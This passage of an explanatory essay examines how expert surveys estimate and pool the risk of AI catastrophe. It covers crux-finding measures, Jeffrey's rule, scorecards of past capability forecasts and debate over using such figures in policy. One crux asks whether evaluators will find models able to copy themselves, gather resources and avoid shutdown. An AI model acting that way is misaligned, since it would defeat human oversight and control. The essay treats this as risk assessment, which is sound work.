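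The sceptics also trusted people to notice the danger and respond. They expected early accidents to lead to regulation and better safeguards. The concerned participants thought competition between companies and countries would keep developers from being careful enough.

These disputes reflected a difference in how the two sides reasoned. One concerned participant said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has six independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening, the first method gives a 1.6% chance of catastrophe and the second gives a 1.6% chance of survival. Both calculations are correct for the steps on their lists. The two sides disagree about which list describes the world and whether the steps are really independent,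 and neither calculation can settle those questions.

### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and AI causing typical well-being to fall below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
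|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two sides agree much more about the long run, with total probabilities of 40% and 30%. The medians for the three periods add up to even closer totals, 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the sceptics. The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median. Many sceptics also considered their own numbers alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

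The two groups agree less than the totals suggest, because they had different disasters in mind, at least for this century. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction by 2100 add up to 15.5%, compared with 3% for the two kinds of very low well-being. The sceptics' medians add up to less than 0.1% for extinction and 6.5% for very low well-being. A sceptic who fears a surveillance state and a researcher who fears extinction can both answer "30%" but want different government policies.

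### Value of information

The organisers wanted to find *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did.

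*Value of information* measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Let *u* be her current risk of catastrophe and *c* her probability of the event. Let *u*₁ be her risk if the event happens and *u*₀ her risk if it doesn't. The study asked for the first three and worked out the last:

*u*₀ = (*u* − *c* × *u*₁) / (1 − *c*)

The measure also needs a distance between an updated probability *a* and an earlier one *b*. The study uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

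D(*a*, *b*) = *a* × log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) × log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

Logarithms here are to base 10. D is zero if the two probabilities are equal, and it grows quickly when a very small probability changes by a large factor. It equals the improvement in her average forecasting score, under a rule that scores the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, if *a* is right and she switches to it from *b*. The value of information is its average over the two possible answers:

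VOI = *c* × D(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*u*₀, *u*)

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two participants, called Yael and Blake in the study, answered as follows.

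| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Current risk, *u* | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance of the finding, *c* | 31.5% | 15% |
| Risk if it happens, *u*₁ | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Risk if it doesn't, *u*₀ | 19.4% | 0.196% |

For Yael, D is 0.0066 if the finding happens and 0.0016 if it doesn't. Her value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032.

That number means little on its own, so the study compares it with the largest value possible, which a crystal ball would provide by showing whether the catastrophe happens:

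−*u* × log *u* − (1 − *u*) × log(1 − *u*)

For Yael this is 0.234, so the METR question is worth 1.35% of a crystal ball. For Blake it is worth about 0.01%. He thinks the finding has a reasonable chance of happening, but it would hardly change his view of the risk.

The answers to some questions would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the anonymous data, gives the example of a sceptic, Eve, who put the risk at 3% and the chance of a set of severe AI cyberattacks by 2030 at 15%. Her estimate of the risk if the attacks happened was still 3%, so she expected to learn nothing about the risk from them.

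The best questions for each side were about whether people they already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, the top question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030, with a median value of 1.15% of the value of a crystal ball. For the concerned group, the top question about events by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, at 2.43%. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast at all if that happened. Participants probably thought that people who reason as they do would change their minds only for good reasons.

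### Value of discrimination

A question can teach one person a lot without bringing two people closer together. *Value of discrimination* measures how much the answer is expected to reduce a disagreement. It adds the divergences in both directions, which simplifies to the difference between two people's probabilities times the difference between their log-odds:

J(*a*, *b*) = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*) = (*a* − *b*) × (log-odds of *a* − log-odds of *b*)

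If J is the current disagreement, J₁ the disagreement if the event happens, J₀ the disagreement if it doesn't, and *c̄* the pair's combined probability of the event, then

VOD = J − [*c̄* × J₁ + (1 − *c̄*) × J₀]

The result is positive if the two expect to disagree less afterwards and negative if they expect to disagree more. The study combines the pair's probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

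Yael gives a 31.5% probability that METR will report the finding and Blake gives 15%, which combine to 22.2%. Their disagreement is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 if METR reports the finding and fall to 0.401 if it doesn't, so the expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or 0.466. The value of discrimination, which is the expected reduction in disagreement, is about 0.026, or 5.35% of the current disagreement.

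Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a 1.22-point fall in the gap, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, by applying the 5.35% directly to the gap. But J doesn't measure the gap in percentage points. The actual gaps are about 30.3 points with the finding and 19.2 without it. Weighted by probability, they average 21.7, so the expected reduction is closer to one point.

Even that one point depends on whose probability of METR reporting the finding we use. The expected gap is still 22.7 points if we use Yael's 31.5%, because a coherent person can't expect her forecast to move in a particular direction. It falls to 20.9 if we use Blake's 15%, because he thinks Yael will probably be reassured. The expected convergence comes almost entirely from their disagreement about whether METR will report the finding. If METR does report it, Yael and Blake will be further apart than they are now.

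The question was still the best one for reducing disagreement. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The question about alignment researchers would instead increase disagreement by about 10% in the median pair, because the concerned person would probably become more worried if the researchers didn't change their minds, while the sceptic's view wouldn't change.

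The study uses an invented example to show how large the measure would be if doubt about AGI were the main source of disagreement. Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%, but both put the risk at 60% if it arrives. Learning whether AGI arrives would remove about 40% of their disagreement in expectation, compared with 5% for the best real crux. A survey could test its own panel by calculating the value of discrimination of "AGI exists by 2035" for each pairing of a member who doubts AGI will arrive with one who expects it.

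### Who took part, and how steady their answers were

The study shows that people can think powerful AI very likely and still consider catastrophe very unlikely, but it doesn't show how common this combination is. The organisers chose participants for their views on risk, clear explanations and willingness to work with others. Most of the sceptics were professional-level forecasters, and few if any were AI researchers who deny that AGI is possible. Sceptics recruited from people who agree with Landgrebe and Smith would presumably have given powerful AI a much lower probability, and doubt about AGI would then explain more of their disagreement with the concerned group.

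With eleven people on each side, one unusual participant can also change which questions rank highest. The researchers checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the original answers. A few of the leading cruxes stayed near the top, but the order of most others was largely due to chance.

The conditional forecasts were sometimes unstable as well. One question supposed that AI had caused two deadly or expensive disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned participants' median risk given such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on a similar version. Their overall median was 25%, so a ten-minute answer to a conditional question can be wrong about whether the condition raises or lowers the risk. Given more time, some participants may have realised that such disasters could frighten governments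 into acting.

The forecasters' records so far don't show which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected at least one AI milestone too late. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

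By 2026, superforecasters had revised their dates for AGI, according to the title of the institute's report on LEAP's eighth wave. This does not necessarily mean that they changed their estimates of risk. If the 2023 sceptics raised their probability of powerful AI by 2100 from 90% to 100% and changed nothing else, their median risk would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. It could rise much more if the past year's progress convinced them that AI will dominate the world well before 2450.

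## Reporting the result and updating it as AI advances

Whether a change in someone's probability of AGI matters depends on how the reader plans to use the figures. A finance ministry that ranks AI against pandemics and nuclear war needs the unconditional risk, because its figures for the other dangers are unconditional too. If it used the risk given AGI, it should also use a conditional risk for pandemics, such as the risk given that someone has released an engineered virus. A team writing emergency instructions for the weeks after AGI arrives needs the conditional risk, because the instructions will be needed only if that happens. Deciding how much to spend now requires both the conditional and the unconditional risk.

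### A programme to buy later

Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would prevent one in ten of the catastrophes AGI might otherwise cause. An official values avoiding a catastrophe at $1 trillion, which is far too low but keeps the numbers simple. She trusts the five panellists equally and thinks one of them is right about everything, so she puts the unconditional risk at 7.3% and the risk once AGI has arrived at 18.6%.

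Today the programme is worth 7.3% × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $7.3 billion, which is less than it costs. If AGI arrives, it will be worth $18.6 billion. She should not buy it now, but should buy it if AGI arrives. If she mistook the conditional figure for today's risk, she would buy it now and lose $2.7 billion on average.

Waiting makes sense only if a late start still works. Suppose the programme would achieve nothing without trained staff and new laws. She gives AGI a 39% chance, and if it arrives she would gain $18.6 billion minus $10 billion, or $8.6 billion. She should pay up to 0.39 × $8.6 billion, or about $3.4 billion, for the staff and laws now, a sum she couldn't work out from either risk figure alone.

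Her decision also depends on her pooling method. If she thought that people's foresight about AGI was unrelated to their judgement of its dangers, she would use 9.2%, and the programme wouldn't be worth buying even after AGI had arrived. If a catastrophe could follow within days of AGI, she would have no time to buy the programme then, so she would have to decide beforehand using the unconditional figure.

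### A one-page report

The official could do these sums only because she had each panellist's answers. A survey report can fit the information she needed on one page. Here is an example report for the panel of five, with an invented survey date.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | Three of five panellists doubt that AGI will arrive this century and put the risk at 2% if it does. The other two expect AGI and put the risk at 20%. |
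| Survey dates | 2–13 November 2026 |
| Major AI news since | AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 20 November |
| People | 5 invited, 5 replied |
| Condition | AGI by the end of 2100 (full definition here) |
| Outcome | AI catastrophe by the end of 2100 (full definition here) |
| Probability of AGI | 5%, 5%, 5%, 90%, 90%; median 5%, mean 39% |
| Line between groups | 50%; nobody answered between 5% and 90% |
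| Risk if AGI arrives | Doubters 2%, expecters 20%; mean 9.2%, or 18.6% if weighted by belief in AGI |
| Risk if AGI doesn't arrive | 0% from all five |
| Unconditional risk | Doubters 0.1%, expecters 18%; mean 7.3%, median 0.1% |
| Pooling rule | Mean with equal weights, chosen before the survey; the geometric mean of odds would give an unconditional risk of 0.9% |
| Left a risk question blank | 0 of 5 |
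| Gave incoherent answers | 0 of 5; no answers excluded |

Analysts should choose the pooling rule before they see any answers, because otherwise they could pick whichever of 0.1%, 0.9% and 7.3% they liked best. The report should state the condition and date for each figure, so that nobody divides figures that rest on different conditions, as happened with Samotsvety's forecasts. If someone leaves a risk question blank, the report should say which group that person belongs to.

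A larger panel needs a chart instead of a list. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues plot the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, and warn readers that these are not confidence intervals. A histogram is better for a divided panel, because two percentiles with values of 5% and 90% show that the experts disagree, but not whether any of their forecasts fall in between.

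### Changing the weights

Suppose the doubters read about the latest AI results and raise their probability of AGI from 5% to 50%, while their view of what AGI would do stays the same. The analyst doesn't need to ask them about the risk again. A formula named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, *Jeffrey's rule*, gives the new figure:

new P(catastrophe) = new P(AGI) × old P(catastrophe | AGI) + new P(no AGI) × old P(catastrophe | no AGI)

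This applies the law of total probability with new weights and the old conditional risks. A doubter's unconditional risk becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0%, or 1%.

| | Doubters at 5% | Doubters at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of AGI | 39% | 66% |
| Doubters' unconditional risk | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median unconditional risk | 0.1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, unconditional | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Mean unconditional risk | 7.3% | 7.8% |
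| Mean conditional risk | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Mean unconditional risk divided by mean probability of AGI | 18.6% | 11.8% |

Three of the five people now give risk estimates ten times as high as before, but the mean has risen by only half a percentage point. Almost all of the original mean came from the two people who expect AGI, and their estimates haven't changed.

In the last row, no panellist has changed their conditional risk, but the ratio has dropped from 18.6% to 11.8% because the doubters' low estimates of the danger now carry more weight. An official who had only the published averages might multiply the old 18.6% by the new 66%, get an unconditional risk of 12.3%, and buy the $10 billion programme. The panellists' own answers give 7.8%, at which the programme still isn't worth its price. To avoid this error, the official has to apply Jeffrey's rule to each panellist separately and then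 pool the results.

### When the news also changes the danger

The rule assumes that the news bears only on whether AGI will arrive. News that AGI is near usually also bears on how fast AI is progressing, which can change the risk estimate. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert put the risk by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

Suppose a doubter's 5% chance of AGI consists of a 0.5% chance before 2040 and a 4.5% chance later in the century. She puts the risk at 11% if AGI comes early, because people would have little time to prepare, and at 1% if it comes late. Her conditional risk is then 2%, as before. After the news, she gives AGI a 45% chance before 2040 and a 5% chance later. Her conditional risk rises to 10%, and her unconditional risk is 5% instead of the 1% in the table. If all three doubters reason like this, the panel's mean rises to 10.2%, and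 the official should buy the programme today.

Jeffrey's rule still works here if the analyst uses three possibilities (early AGI, late AGI and no AGI) instead of two, since the news changed only their probabilities. If a survey asks for the risk at several arrival dates, analysts can therefore update its results for longer before they need a new survey.

Other news changes the conditional risks however finely the survey divides the dates. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by bringing their forecasts forward. The most bullish of them had given even odds that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027, if nobody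 deliberately slows progress substantially. But AI that speeds up AI research is also evidence about how quickly AGI would lead to something stronger. One of the main reasons the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave a low conditional risk was that they thought this step would be slow, so an analyst would have to ask them again.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials decide in advance which events should make them reassess their plans. Their examples include AI completing multi-week software projects on its own and AI doing more than half of AI research. A survey organiser could use similar triggers and, when one occurs, first ask a small random sample of the panel the conditional question again. If their answers haven't changed, the organiser can keep everyone else's conditional answers and update only the weights.

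If someone's probabilities are coherent, there is a limit to how much a single event can raise their estimate of the risk. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, imagines a person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. When the attack happens, that person's estimate rises to one in a thousand. But if *u* is the old risk and *c* the probability of the event, the new risk can't be more than *u*/*c*, because the probability that the event and a catastrophe both happen can't be more than *u*. The attack had a 1% chance, so it can multiply the risk by at most 100, to one in ten thousand. Someone whose estimate rises further than that either stated too low a risk beforehand or has changed their mind about more than the attack.

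### How capability forecasts have fared

Doubts about what AI will be able to do can be checked within a few years, and often sooner. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems had been solved at the time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved another, on the equations for fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

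The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

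One event can't show that 60% was wrong, but the experts misjudged how soon the event would come. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 means about 6% a year, and the event came about a year after the survey. The result does show which experts' forecasts were closer. On squared error, a common score where lower is better, the quarter of experts who had given more than 81% score below 0.04, while the quarter who had given less than 30% score above 0.49.

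OpenAI has said it won't seek Millennium Prize money, so a question about whether AI would win the prize might never resolve to yes. Survey writers who want to score their forecasters should instead ask whether AI would solve one of the prize problems.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, scored many such forecasts in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd lists his own mistakes too, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) adds that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters still put the chance of such a result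 by the end of the year at only 5%.

| What people forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
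| Score on FrontierMath | Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |

These misses aren't independent, because AI progress sped up after 2024 and anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return would have guessed too low on nearly every benchmark. Todd points out that forecasts that AI would have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now have held up. Some people also expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by July 2026 AI was advancing at about 75% of the pace in their own scenario of very fast progress.

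We can also learn less about AGI doubters from the results than one might expect. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the events of 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI can correctly predict rising scores and still think AGI is far off. But people who doubted AGI because they thought AI would soon stop improving have much less reason for their doubt than they did in 2024.

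### Scoring the danger

A conditional risk can't be tested in a comparable way before AGI arrives, and even then it would take more than one AGI to learn much. If AGI arrives and no catastrophe follows, that is an outcome to which the doubters gave 98% and the expecters 80%. Someone who had considered the two views equally credible should then put 55% on the doubters' view, since 0.98/(0.98 + 0.80) is 0.55. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favoring the expecters' view by ten to one, but perhaps nobody would survive to use it.

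Forecasts about dangerous abilities are a partial substitute. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 30% chance that in 2025 OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it that year, from "medium" to "high". Underestimating how much AI could help an attacker is closer to underestimating the danger than misjudging how well it will do on a maths test. But the forecast didn't cover how often such help leads to mass death.

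Researchers can also test whether good forecasters, human or machine, are also good at conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried this about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what would have happened. That would measure skill at conditional and causal forecasting, though a forecaster who understands the game may not understand AGI.

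### The argument against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that AGI is not a milestone, also think governments shouldn't rely on any of these risk figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that one-off events can have probabilities, but argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, and that nobody can justify a number for AI risk.

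Insurers can justify their estimates by counting past accidents, but there are no past extinctions from AI to count. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, deaths that AI has already caused don't help either, because people worry about future systems, not current ones. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of thousands of small impacts with physics, but no theory of technology and government is good enough to do the same for AI. Estimates of AI risk therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave answers at least a hundred times smaller.

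Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the events' probabilities range from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better, even with a logarithmic score.

That number is so large because few of the events are rare and the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. Detecting someone who says 1% about one-in-a-million events would take even fewer. If she were right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 300 independent events would happen. So researchers could find out who exaggerates rare risks in general. Whether that person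 also exaggerates the risk from AI is a separate question, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts are harder to answer there.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the risk estimates are biased upward, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. Since then, most forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities, but that doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate its danger. Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, and Narayanan is one of the researchers behind LEAP. They favor policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

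That last claim is itself a forecast. A reader of the essay replied that if the numbers are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Hickman makes a similar point and asks how much restrictions would raise the risk. An official who turns down the $10 billion programme is acting as if the risk were below 10%, even if she never writes down a number. Policies that help even at negligible risk are a sensible place to start, but she also needs to know whether they would be enough if the risk is high.

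Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a principle about how governments should behave, and someone could accept it while thinking the risk is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if extinction counts as bad enough, even a tiny probability would justify any policy. This is a good reason to distrust arguments that rest on one chance in a billion. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive calls for precautions. The warning has less force against that argument, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than 1%.

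Another reader of the essay raised a problem that better-calibrated forecasters wouldn't solve. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid on course for Earth, and everyone is sure that engineers will divert it. The probability of extinction is close to zero, but it would be a terrible mistake to cancel the mission because the risk is so low. Estimates of AI risk can have the same flaw. The sceptics whose median was 0.12% partly relied on governments to respond to early accidents, so a government that decided not to respond because the estimate was low would remove part of the basis for it.

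Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show them what difference a decision would make. The official with the $10 billion programme had to assume that it would prevent one catastrophe in ten. She could ask the panel to estimate that fraction, much as the sample questionnaire asks about a delay, and to estimate the risk if the government does nothing.
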